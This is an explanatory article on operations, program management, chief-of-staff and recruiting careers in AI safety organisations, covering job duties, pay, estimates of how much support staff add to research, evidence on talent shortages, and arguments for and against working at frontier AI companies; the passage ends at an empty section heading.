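# Operations, program management and recruiting jobs in AI safety

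## What the jobs are and who recommends them

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The organisations that do it range from nonprofits with fewer than ten staff to teams inside the companies that build the most capable models. Some of their employees run the office, organise programs, support leaders, help researchers keep to their plans or recruit, and do no research themselves. In *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours rates the senior versions of these jobs "Recommended", which it defines as a career that may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. It relied mostly on interviews with people in the field and two surveys of employers, so the rating largely reflects the views of people who hire for these jobs.

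What a safety team produces depends on the kind of organization it belongs to. OpenAI's posting *Program Manager, Safety* lists the output of its Safety Systems team as evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), safeguards, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and decisions about deployment. A nonprofit may produce papers, courses, conferences or grants. Little of this is one researcher's work. OpenAI's safety review, for example, draws on research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff, and the company wanted a program manager to gather their answers and make sure someone dealt with each risk.

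### The roles

Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running: finance, legal matters, staff, offices, events and internal systems. Much of an operations manager's day starts with requests from other people, such as an invoice to pay, a visa for a new colleague or a contract for a supplier. At Palisade Research, a nonprofit that informs policymakers about AI risks, the *Operations Generalist* handles all of these and also helps with recruiting and events. Besides getting the bill paid or the contract signed, an operations manager writes down the procedure so that the next request of the same kind takes less time.

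A chief operating officer (COO) deals with larger questions, such as whether to double the organisation's staff in a year. The COO helps make that decision and then sets up the management structure, hiring process and pay policy it requires. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the job resembles strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to carry out the plan. In a small team, the COO may also run events or a hiring round themselves. As the organisation grows, they can hire a director of operations to take over that work.

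A chief of staff works for one leader, the "principal". Some extend what the principal can do by sitting in on most of their meetings, managing their inbox and helping with everything. Others take over a whole area of the principal's work, such as a hiring round or the chief executive's public communications. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, advertised three such posts in late 2025 and described a typical day in *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. The chief of staff sets daily goals for both people, spends one to three hours in the principal's meetings, and then recommends what to delegate, track and follow up. The rest of the day goes to discussions with the principal and the chief of staff's own projects, which might include writing a memo on how much of the division's work bets on transformative AI arriving soon, or launching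 a call for research proposals, from the timetable to the publicity.

Program managers design and run structured activities such as fellowships, workshops, conferences and publication series. They start from a goal, for example drawing security engineers into the field, and research whether a program could serve it. They then propose a strategy and criteria for success, work out the content with experts, run the program, and keep some record of what it achieved.

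A technical program manager plans and coordinates technical projects across teams but doesn't do the research. In its 2026 posting *Technical Program Management, Alignment*, Anthropic expects the manager to run three or four projects at once for its alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. For example, if researchers want a model evaluated, the manager works out with them what they need to learn, finds contributors inside and outside the company, and delivers the result on a tight deadline. The manager also handles contracts for outside collaborators and settles unusual cases.

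OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* is a similar job. The manager turns vague goals into plans with milestones and named owners, and writes memos that let leaders decide quickly. The manager also schedules meetings, cleans up the project tracker and follows up on unfinished tasks. OpenAI warns applicants that some projects will be "small, practical, or unglamorous".

Google DeepMind's *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* oversees the delivery of data used to train the company's Gemini models to behave safely, both example answers to imitate and material for reward-based training. The manager has to understand the safety evaluations well enough to check that they measure the right problem. The manager also prepares executive reviews and manages other technical program managers.

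Research managers help researchers set goals, keep to plans and solve problems, while others direct the science. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, employs them in Berkeley and London. Three current and former research managers at MATS have described the work, which is mostly conversation. Daniel Filan talks with trainees and their mentors, helps them communicate with each other, and discusses what the trainees will do next. Jeffrey Heninger finds that some trainees want to go deep into their research topic, some need help with scheduling, and others need to talk to someone about the strain of an intensive program. Avery Griffin tries to learn in half an hour how someone is doing, including things they haven't brought up. After a good meeting, the trainee has a plan, or the two have at least identified the obstacle.

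Accounts differ on how technical a research manager must be. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a January 2026 post from 80,000 Hours, relays the views of Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. It says that a great research manager often need not be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. The research managers at MATS write that friendliness and support are not enough without a technical background, and that people in the role often have advanced degrees in subjects such as computer science or physics. Both accounts can be true, since a person may be able to follow an experiment without being able to invent one. But an executive coach who read only the 80,000 Hours post might overestimate their chances of getting the job.

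To fill a vacancy, a recruiter agrees with the hiring manager on what the job requires, approaches likely candidates, designs or runs a work test, and keeps the hiring round moving. Some recruiters work outside the hiring organisation, such as the headhunters at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. According to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (2026), a hiring manager describes the need, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human refines the list. A recruiter who knows the field can also refer a strong runner-up to another organisation, so one search can help fill two jobs.

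### Hard ops and soft ops

People in the field divide this work by how much it depends on knowing AI safety. Hard ops is specialist work, such as accounting, law and payroll, that an outside professional can do without that knowledge. Soft ops covers program, talent and general management work in which knowledge of the field affects daily decisions. For example, someone planning a workshop on AI evaluations has to know whose work matters, which guests disagree and about what, and whether another group recently ran a similar event. Topaz (2026) argues that soft ops takes deep knowledge of the field, usually called "context", and mission alignment, which means caring about the organisation's goal.

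The division affects what employers ask of applicants. 80,000 Hours reports that even small organisations almost always give payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants, leaving the COO to make the judgement calls. It also reports that employers ask for less knowledge of AI safety for clearly defined jobs, such as building a personnel or IT system.

Job titles don't match this distinction well, though. BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations* would make sure that outside accountants and lawyers did the bookkeeping and legal work, rather than doing it personally. They would also build the system for choosing the organisation's next seventeen or more employees.

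### From eight staff to a frontier company

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety and biosecurity, had eight staff when it advertised that post and planned to have more than 25 within a year. The job covered recruiting, onboarding, contracts, benefits and coordinating payroll. It also included finding and furnishing a new office in San Francisco, and arranging visas and housing for ten to twenty visiting entrepreneurs. A larger organisation would split this work among several departments. BlueDot Impact offered $150,000 to $225,000 for the job.

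In a small team, recruiting often takes up much of the week for a generalist, the field's loose label for somebody in a non-research role that draws on several skills. In *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist*, Harsimran described the second operations post at a nonprofit that brings together scientists from different countries as about 40% hiring and about 30% internal systems. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, had grown to more than 40 staff before it sought its first in-house recruiter. According to FAR.AI's *Recruiter*, the person hired would handle five to eight vacancies at a time, from researchers to event staff, while the organisation roughly doubled in size.

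A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models, divides recruiting into much narrower jobs. OpenAI's *Recruiter, AI/ML Research* works inside the research organisation, hires only researchers, engineers and scientists, and builds relationships with candidates before a job opens. A "sourcing partner" helps find them. OpenAI's *Recruiting Ops Analyst* provides data and reports to the recruiters, sourcers and coordinators.

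Program management has specialisms, and jobs with similar titles can have very different entry requirements. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Research* (2026) plans how research teams share computing power, prepares evaluations for model launches and may have to respond to incidents at weekends. Anthropic wants a background in machine-learning research or engineering for this post. For the alignment post, it accepts experience from consulting or start-ups and counts experience working with researchers as a bonus.

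| Employer | Post | Experience | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research program manager, alignment | 4+ years in program management, operations, recruiting or similar | $162,000–$240,000 plus equity |
| Google DeepMind | Senior technical program manager, AI safety | 8+ years leading large programs, plus management experience | $183,000–$271,000 plus bonus and equity |
| Anthropic | Technical program manager, alignment | 5+ years as chief of staff, program manager or similar | $210,000–$290,000 |
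| OpenAI | Recruiter, AI/ML research | Significant recruiting experience in technical fields | $216,000–$240,000 plus equity |
| Anthropic | Technical program manager, research | Machine-learning research or engineering, plus several years building technical programs | $365,000–$435,000 |

Anthropic's lowest salary for the research post is $75,000 above its highest for the alignment post. Anthropic does not explain the gap, but the obvious difference between the two posts' requirements is technical background. Readers who hear that safety teams want "program managers" may therefore want to check whether a job requires a technical background.

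### Who else gives the advice

Besides research managers, Kidd's list of needs, as 80,000 Hours reported it in January 2026, included executives, founders, communicators, mid-career professionals and people willing to take support roles. On executives, the post said that readers who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI. It said research management was neglected because people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours added that other leaders in the field were telling it much the same.

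Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advertisement that leadership capacity had become an increasingly important constraint as it grew, and that hiring chiefs of staff had helped to ease it. Its division for global catastrophic risks, which covers AI and pandemics among other dangers, expected to give out more than $500 million in 2025. The technical AI safety team had tripled in a year to six people, who handled about $150 million in annual grants, or some $25 million each. The reasoning is that an hour saved for the head of such a team affects a great deal of money. This is the simplest form of the multiplier argument, the claim that a support role does good by raising the output of many other people. Coefficient Giving gave no measurement of the effect, though a job advertisement would not normally include one.

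These advisers are all involved in hiring. MATS hires research managers, Coefficient Giving was filling its own vacancies, and 80,000 Hours supplies candidates to employers. According to De Santis, its headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. This work gives 80,000 Hours an unusually close view of what employers ask for. It also means that a larger pool of applicants makes its work easier.

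80,000 Hours describes several drawbacks of the path. Research earns more acclaim than operations, and outsiders may never see what operations staff contribute. The work involves many mundane decisions and can seem less stimulating than other careers, at least at first. Many of the organisations are small, so senior hires sometimes do administrative tasks. Applicants will probably also have to learn a good deal about AI safety before anyone hires them, even if they have an impressive record elsewhere.

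80,000 Hours says salaries at AI safety organisations are often good by nonprofit standards, but that people with the right experience may earn more elsewhere. For example, FAR.AI offered its first recruiter $110,000 to $140,000, for somebody with four to six years' experience. OpenAI's research recruiter job starts at $216,000 before equity, though it may call for a more senior person.

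## How much these jobs add to research

Someone who turns down a better-paid job to run operations for a safety team needs a reason to think the team will achieve more as a result. The multiplier argument is that they might save researchers and leaders time, or fill vacancies sooner and with better people.

### Where the extra output comes from

Researchers lose time to tasks unrelated to research. *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, an older 80,000 Hours career review that draws on a 2017 survey and input from 12 people who had worked in these roles, gives fixing the internet and buying food as examples. An operations manager can take over such tasks or remove their causes, for instance by changing how the organisation names and shares files so that colleagues no longer have to ask for access.

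An hour of a leader's time can matter more than an hour of someone else's, because the leader's decisions affect what everyone else does. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that the job was valuable partly because it freed the chief executive to work on more urgent questions of strategy. The benefit to research depends on how the chief executive uses that time.

Recruiters add research time by filling posts sooner. Suppose a recruiter fills eight research posts in a year, each a month sooner than the organisation would have alone. The organisation gains eight months of research, or two thirds of a researcher's year. The field as a whole gains less if the new researchers come from other safety organisations. Hiring better people could matter more than hiring faster, since a researcher may stay for years. This is hard to check because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

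Some support work also produces results of its own. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that a conference in Puerto Rico had started much of the later work on AI safety and strategy, and had probably mattered more than any single recent piece of research. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute held the conference, and most of the work behind it required operations skills.

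### A worked example

Suppose a team has 20 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and a good operations hire frees three hours a week for each of them. That makes 60 hours, the working time of 1.5 full-time researchers. Without this person, the team would have hired the next-best candidate, who would have freed two hours each, or 40 hours in total. The good hire therefore adds 20 hours a week, or half a full-time researcher, which is a third of the first estimate.

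The other two thirds reflect replaceability, meaning how much of a hire's work the next-best candidate would have done anyway. In general, for *n* researchers who work *w* hours a week, a hire who frees *h* hours each, where the next-best candidate would free *r*, adds this many full-time researchers:

*n* × (*h* − *r*) / *w*

With eight researchers instead of 20, and the same hours, the answer falls to 0.2. It also depends heavily on *r*. If the team of 20 would have left the post empty for six months before hiring the next-best candidate, *r* is zero for half the year. The good hire then adds 1.5 researchers for the first six months and 0.5 for the next six, an average of 1.0 over the year.

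The formula treats all hours as equally useful, which they aren't. Three free hours in one block may let a researcher finish an experiment, while the same time in five-minute pieces may add little to their research. The formula also leaves out reliability. Carrick Flynn, who started at FHI as an office manager, told 80,000 Hours that having to check whether a colleague has finished a task splits one's attention. Flynn would take ten slow, steady colleagues over one fast one who sometimes fails to finish tasks.

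The formula also covers only one organisation. As 80,000 Hours points out, whoever takes a job frees the next-best candidate to do good elsewhere. Suppose that candidate joins another team of 20 and saves each researcher half an hour a week more than the person the team would otherwise have hired. The field then gains the equivalent of another 0.25 of a researcher. But if the person who took the first job would otherwise have run operations at a different safety organisation, the loss there has to be subtracted from the total.

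### What managers say a hire is worth

In 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and from which many AI safety organisations grew. It asked what they would pay for another hire like their recent ones, with the hire's value over three years measured in donations.

| Recent hire | Median | Average | Average without one outlier |
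|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1.0m | $7.6m | $3.6m |
| Junior | $0.25m | $1.2m | Not given |

A single answer more than doubled the senior average, so the median is a better guide to what a typical leader thought. The median was about $330,000 a year for a senior hire and $83,000 for a junior one. The leaders were told to allow for the possibility of hiring someone else, so in principle their figures already account for replaceability. But 80,000 Hours did not split the figures by role, so the averages combine researchers, managers, outreach staff and operations staff.

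80,000 Hours then asked a couple of managers specifically about operations hires. Kyle Scott, who hired and managed operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. Snyder-Beattie valued an excellent hire near the high end of the survey results, and added that a typical project manager at FHI brought in about $1 million a year in grants.

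Scott's junior figure is close to the survey median, but the senior figure is five times the median. Both managers were valuing the kind of staff they had hired, and 80,000 Hours approached them to confirm an impression it already had. It called the numbers highly approximate. The grant income is real money rather than an estimate, but the researchers named in the applications presumably helped win it.

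These valuations are weak evidence for a small AI safety team today, because only some of the organisations worked on AI and what a leader would pay for a hire depends on how much money the organisation has. Many of the leaders surveyed thought a good colleague was worth far more than a salary, but the survey can't show that an operations colleague was worth more than a researcher.

### Estimates of time saved

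According to the same review, the operations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit, allows researchers there to spend more than 95% of their work time on research. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it got this figure or give an earlier one for comparison. Two of the people it consulted worked at MIRI.

If MIRI researchers already spend 95% of their time on research, a new operations hire could free at most two hours of each researcher's 40-hour week. The hire could still help by keeping the figure at 95% as the team grew, or by making the research hours more productive.

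The office manager of Trajan House, a shared building in Oxford, surveyed users about how many additional productive hours a week they got from working there. The 50 responses averaged 5.9 hours. With 50 to 80 regular users, the manager estimated a total of over 400 hours a week, worth more than $1 million a year at $50 an hour, a rate the manager thought much too low. A total of 400 hours would require nearly 70 users. With 50 users, the total would be 295 hours, worth about $770,000 a year at the same rate.

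Only some of these hours are due to the manager, because the building's desks, meals and nearby colleagues would help under a mediocre manager too. If a very good manager accounts for one of the 5.9 hours, the gain is 50 to 80 hours a week, or between one and two full-time workers, which would still be a lot for one job. The manager advised readers to treat the numbers with caution, and was recruiting a successor at the time.

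The estimate doesn't apply directly to a small AI safety team. Many of the building's users did not work on AI, and according to *Trajan House current goals and updates*, four tenants, including FHI, have left. Each improvement would benefit fewer people on a team of eight, but if the team has no operations staff, each researcher may be losing more hours.

The estimate closest to AI safety research comes from MATS. Its trainees think, on average, that research management helps them get 18% more done during the program. A manager supports about six trainees, and so adds about 6 × 0.18, or 1.08, trainees' worth of work. Daniel Filan, who makes this calculation, thinks the trainees' figures are plausibly but not obviously accurate. If the real gain were 9%, a manager would add about half a trainee's worth of work.

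The MATS trainees were comparing their manager with no manager, so the 1.08 does not account for what a replacement manager would have added. It also leaves out what the manager might have done instead. A manager who could do as much research as an average trainee would add only 0.08 of a researcher more by managing than by doing research. This hardly matters for Filan, who had already decided against a research career.

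The benefit probably varies a lot between people. One former trainee said that having a research manager more than doubled their productivity. Experienced researchers on a small team may need less of this help than trainees in an intensive program.

In late 2022, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, tried to estimate how much good an extra dollar does in operations management compared with an extra dollar across all positions. The contributor asked 75 people at organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended and 259 members of an online forecasting group, and received eleven estimates. The median of the eleven probability distributions had an average multiplier of about 4.5, with a 90% range from 1.3 to 13. The respondents disagreed widely, and two of the estimates had averages of roughly 136 and 1,360.

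The contributor then multiplied the result by a rough estimate of what the whole movement achieves. This gave a reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) of about 0.07 percentage points for every billion dollars spent on operations management, compared with about 0.016 points for the movement as a whole. The contributor warned that such results could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that margin seems too small given how much the answers varied.

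The multiplier surprised its author, who had expected something near 1. If operations did several times as much good per dollar as other work, leaders should move money into it until the difference disappeared. One reader's explanation was that operations positions might be very valuable but easy to fill. In that case, creating a position would do a lot of good, but any particular applicant would add little by taking it. Eleven guesses are too few to distinguish this from a real shortage of operations staff.

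None of these estimates comes from comparing the research output of similar teams with and without a given hire. Such a comparison would be difficult because safety teams are few and varied, and teams that add operations staff are often growing for other reasons.

### What could cancel the gain

If a team's research is worthless, support work that adds half a researcher's time is worthless too. 80,000 Hours argues that even very talented people sometimes get little done because their organisation is badly run or lacks sensible goals, and that a COO helps set those goals. This answers the concern for senior jobs. But an operations associate who books flights has little say over the research agenda, so for junior applicants the choice of organisation probably matters more than the choice of role.

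Support staff also take up some of the time they save researchers. Suppose the good hire in the worked example introduces a weekly progress report that takes each of the 20 researchers half an hour. That adds up to ten hours a week, half of the hire's 20-hour advantage over the next-best candidate. Flynn told 80,000 Hours that much of a team's value comes from how easily its members coordinate, and that colleagues can't quickly rely on someone with different priorities. Flynn meant this as a reason to hire people who share the team's values and ways of thinking, but it's also a reason for a small team to wait until it has enough work for the post. 80,000 Hours notes that small organisations can often get by with few systems, and that operations becomes much more important as a team grows from five people to more than 30.

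Credit is hard to assign as well. Suppose a paper needed a researcher to write it, an operations manager to get the researcher a visa, and a funder to pay for both. Each can truthfully say the paper would not exist without them, so adding up their claims counts one paper three times. Someone choosing a job can avoid this problem by comparing what would happen if they took it with what would happen if they didn't. They still have to guess at the second outcome, as the leaders did in 2017. Leaders may undervalue operations work as well as overvalue it, because colleagues tend to take it for granted until something breaks.

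### Support work at frontier AI companies

At a frontier AI company, speeding up research can be harmful. A recruiter there may help fill posts sooner on the team training the next model as well as on the team testing whether it is safe. According to an abstract of 80,000 Hours' review of jobs at these companies (Koehler, 2023), the vast majority of roles there probably speed up AI progress, including roles outside research and engineering.

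Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should leave frontier AI companies. He argued in October 2026 that safety work inside these companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model (Bengio 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He also rejects the claim that one company or country must reach advanced AI first because its rivals would handle it worse, arguing that none of them is prepared to build it safely. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and wants recruits, but his argument doesn't depend on where people go after they leave.

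Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how good intentions can add to the race. Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, a job that, like operations, helps other people do research. Employees who believe that Anthropic will behave better than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, the company first doubted whether it should work on AI capabilities at all, and later came to see advancing them as desirable. This is one former employee's view, but it matters for the multiplier argument because an operations manager who makes the whole company more efficient helps it stay ahead, whatever their reasons for joining.

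There is a serious case for staying. Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources to change things than outsiders do. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, also reports that many safety researchers at these companies fear less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Benton left anyway to join METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems independently of the companies that build them.

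The worry that a less conscientious person would take over is an argument from replaceability, and its strength depends on the job. If a company could quickly find an equally competent payroll manager, a safety-minded one makes little difference, good or bad, by taking or keeping the job. A program manager on an alignment team makes more decisions that a careless successor could get wrong, such as which evaluation to finish before a launch. An exceptional recruiter for the whole research division is hard to replace, and may therefore speed up the company's most dangerous work more than an average recruiter would.

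In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours calls jobs at these companies an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but says that "the impact is hard to assess". It sees great potential for career growth and for reducing risk in some roles, but also a risk of substantial harm, and it says people should probably avoid some roles. In a 2024 post about an update to the review, 80,000 Hours and Koehler wrote that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these jobs. They still thought some people should take them, depending on the type of work and the company.

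Some safety-minded people have moved to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, work that directly affects how the models behave. Coordinating an alignment project affects this fairly directly, while running offices or hiring for the whole company does so much less directly.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that some of the jobs 80,000 Hours selects for its job board at these companies look like engineering support or lobbying, with no focus on safety. In response to separate criticism about OpenAI, the head of the job board said that listing a job does not mean endorsing the employer. By then, the board had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Under that rule, a program manager for OpenAI's alignment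 team might qualify, but a general recruiter or office manager would not.

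## Whether such people are scarce

In the worked example, a good operations hire added much less when a strong runner-up could have done most of the same work. An applicant therefore adds more when good candidates are scarce. An employer who complains of a shortage may mean that few people apply, that hundreds apply but few meet the standard, or that suitable people exist but won't take the job at the salary offered. The remedy depends on which is true. Publicity brings in more applications, training or a lower standard increases the number of applicants who qualify, and higher pay may attract people who would otherwise stay in their current jobs.

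### Reversals since 2017

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017), the survey that asked leaders what a hire was worth, also asked which skills they needed more of. Operations came well behind management and generalist research. In March 2018, an 80,000 Hours article by Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda called operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. When 80,000 Hours repeated its survey that June, leaders put operations first (*2018 talent gaps survey*, 2018).

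| Skill | Mentions in 2017 | Mentions in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 23 | 41 |
| Management | 33 | 37 |
| Generalist researchers | 33 | 33 |
| Administrators, assistants, office managers | 16 | 14 |

Each leader could name a skill twice, once for their own organisation and once for effective altruism as a whole, so the 41 mentions came from at least 21 of the 37 people surveyed. Mentions of administrators and office managers fell slightly, which suggests the new demand was for people who could run an organisation's systems rather than for junior staff.

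Some leaders may have read the article before they answered. The 2018 survey also asked what organisations would need over the next five years, and an employer can need many staff who are easy to hire. In 2017, 80,000 Hours came closer to describing a shortage when it wrote that many organisations could not hire as many good operations and administrative staff as they wanted, though it did not count failed searches. In April 2019, it added a note to both surveys saying that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was more useful to discuss which specific skills were so lacking that they held back work on particular problems.

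In 2019, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, objected to the word "operations". The manager wrote that people used it for skills that barely overlapped, and that many of the jobs demanded a lot of skill but offered little autonomy and comparatively little pay. An organisation that can't find an accountant has a different problem from one that can't find a chief of staff, and readers can't distinguish the two problems in a survey that groups both jobs under one heading.

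EA Norway, a national effective altruism group, planned a camp to help organisations find operations staff and received a grant for it in March 2019. Chung, Evjen and Ljønes first held nine interviews at eight organisations and sorted the answers into twelve kinds of problem. Eighteen operations staff then voted on which were most pressing. Evjen and Ljønes list the top five as documenting policies and processes, keeping staff, finding time for strategy, sharing good practice between organisations, and culture. Recruitment was not among them, and the group dropped the camp.

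EA Norway already had money for the camp, which gave it an incentive to find that people needed one. That makes its result more persuasive. But the eighteen voters already held operations jobs, and the vote left out any chief executive who had tried and failed to hire someone like them. Chung and colleagues still thought recruitment was nearly as important as before, but they found other problems more urgent. One of those was keeping staff, which also affects recruitment because organisations have to replace the operations staff who leave.

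The jobs then became harder to get. 80,000 Hours lightly edited its 2018 article in 2020, and wrote in a note at the top that more people in effective altruism had become interested in operations, partly because of the article. Employers also seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the movement. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, and the remaining openings were fewer and more competitive. Eli Nathan (2021) observed in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* that people were discussing these careers less than before.

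In early 2022, an anonymous policy worker asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the note was wrong, because senior people at three or more organisations had told them they lacked operations staff. One hiring manager replied that there had never been a shortage. Around 2018, a search brought in 50 or more applications worth reading, and a typical round had two or three highly skilled candidates. By 2022, rounds regularly drew more than 100 applications and about ten strong candidates, though at a different employer. A recruiter at Coefficient Giving could easily name more than ten organisations or projects that were struggling to find skilled operations people who shared their goals.

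Both could be right, because the hiring manager's employers were fully remote and could recruit anywhere, while many of the struggling organisations seemed to want someone in the San Francisco Bay Area. People in the discussion also had different jobs in mind. A former operations worker at a Berkeley AI research centre rated the need for junior project managers at 5 out of 10, for COOs at 7 and for chiefs of staff or personal assistants at 9. The hiring manager later accepted that other organisations probably had more trouble hiring, and suggested that they lacked executives and founders.

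Demand had also changed. 80,000 Hours wrote in a later version of its 2018 advice that the broad points still applied, and cited the growth in effective altruism funding in 2021 and 2022.

### The case for a shortage today

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. According to its *Survey results*, these employers had a hard time finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The summary doesn't give the number of employers who mentioned each group. Operations managers, program managers and recruiters are not on the list.

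80,000 Hours claims more broadly in its 2026 career review that employers struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, including COOs, directors of operations and senior program managers as well as chiefs of staff. It cites two surveys, its own and one by a grantmaker it does not name, which makes the second hard for outsiders to check. If its own survey is the one from 2025, the published summary supports the claim only for chiefs of staff.

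The review mostly describes a shortage of qualified people. Hiring managers rarely see an applicant who combines management experience, knowledge of AI safety and good strategic judgement. But one expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested.

In April 2026, the organisers of the Generator Residency, a training program for generalists, reported that research vacancies at many organisations they knew attracted dozens of qualified applicants. They said vacancies outside research often drew hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people with enough mission alignment, context and general competence. The organisers relied on their own hiring experience and on accounts from unnamed organisations in their networks.

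The range covers both a comfortable search, with five qualified applicants for one vacancy, and a failed one, with none. The organisers were also describing jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides, which excludes hard ops. Part of the shortage they describe would disappear if employers required less of this knowledge, but their hires might then make worse decisions.

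The organisers expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programs for other careers to train around 300, a ratio of seven or eight to one. They also estimated that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in non-research roles, a ratio of roughly ten to one. Compared with the jobs that exist, the training doesn't look obviously skewed towards research.

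A better reason to suspect a gap is that the 300 include future journalists, political staff and founders. The organisers estimated that only five to ten generalists a year get jobs in field-building (drawing people into AI safety and helping them find work there) through fellowships. But someone can learn to run a budget or a conference in an ordinary job, without a fellowship.

Job advertisements provide a larger sample. A fellow in a field-building program used the 80,000 Hours job board's skill labels to analyse 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the board between March 2023 and March 2026.

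| Group | Postings | With an operations label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All postings | 3,654 | 702 | 19.2% |
| Large AI companies | 645 | 42 | 6.5% |
| Leadership posts | 349 | 124 | 35.5% |

Until mid-2024, the operations label also covered strategy. A rough correction for this lowers the overall share to about 15%, and the leadership figure is probably too high as well. The contrast with research is still large, since research skills appear in 43% of all postings but only 8.6% of leadership posts.

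The low figure for AI companies partly reflects the job board's limits on what it lists from OpenAI.

The count of job postings measures demand, not how hard the jobs are to fill. An employer could advertise 50 operations jobs and fill them all within a month. Better signs of a shortage would be vacancies that stay open for a long time, repeated advertisements for the same job, and rising pay, but the count doesn't cover these. Employers also fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so the count probably misses some of the jobs that are hardest to fill.

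### Senior researchers may be scarcer

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded instead that a major limit on technical organisations was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations with money to spend still turn away promising people and hire those who need little guidance. MATS also found growing demand for people who support research and manage projects across organisations, but did not present this as the main constraint.

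Support staff can relieve a shortage of supervisors up to a point. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision and gives each junior two and a half, enough for four juniors. If an operations manager does five hours of the researcher's paperwork each week, the researcher can supervise two more. A research manager can save more time by helping juniors plan their work. But neither can usually judge which experiment is worth running, so eventually the team needs another senior researcher. Until it finds one, a recruiter who brings in more juniors adds little.

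The two diagnoses may differ because the groups spoke to different people. MATS concentrated on technical safety, where a lack of supervisors is easy to see. The Residency's organisers run programs that bring people into the field and know many employers who do the same. MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it gains little from reporting that organisations can't absorb them. However, it also concluded that fellowships like its own play a crucial role in hiring.

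Hiring needs also vary with an organisation's size. In an earlier round of 31 interviews, in the winter and spring of 2024, the same program found that technical organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly. Their founders usually handled management themselves. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to people who could manage staff, projects and research. Safety teams at the largest AI companies gave priority to experimental researchers.

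A leader with eight staff and a leader with 25 could therefore give opposite answers about what the field lacks, and both be right about their own organisation. BlueDot Impact planned to grow from eight staff to 25 within a year. 80,000 Hours expects senior management and operations to become an even tighter constraint as donors try to spend tens of billions of dollars on making AI go well. It knows of one nonprofit planning to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year.

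The 2024 interviewers wrote that the wider economy had plenty of management skill, and that safety organisations often succeeded in hiring managers with little exposure to the field. But too few such managers were arriving, and too few researchers were moving into management, to meet the demand. This is closer to a lack of applicants than to a lack of qualified people. The interviewers' account conflicts with the Residency organisers' view that context is essential for soft ops.

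A smaller interview study from 2026 found employers divided. Two generalists who were trying to enter the field themselves contacted about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written response, mostly from governance and field-building groups. One leader of a small, established research organisation had solved its latest operations problem by hiring someone through a referral, and did not consider operations hiring a top challenge. By contrast, someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the roles they match in a year are close to AI safety operations.

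Several participants said that open hiring rounds had brought in few applications, whereas the Residency's organisers reported hundreds. Participants also thought there might be plenty of motivated junior generalists but too few senior professionals with experience in operations, management or dealing with outside institutions. The two interviewers acknowledged that their position inclined them to see a gap. They also pointed out that referrals can hide a gap, since an organisation that has just hired a colleague's friend may not notice a shortage until that person leaves.

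### Pay and publicity

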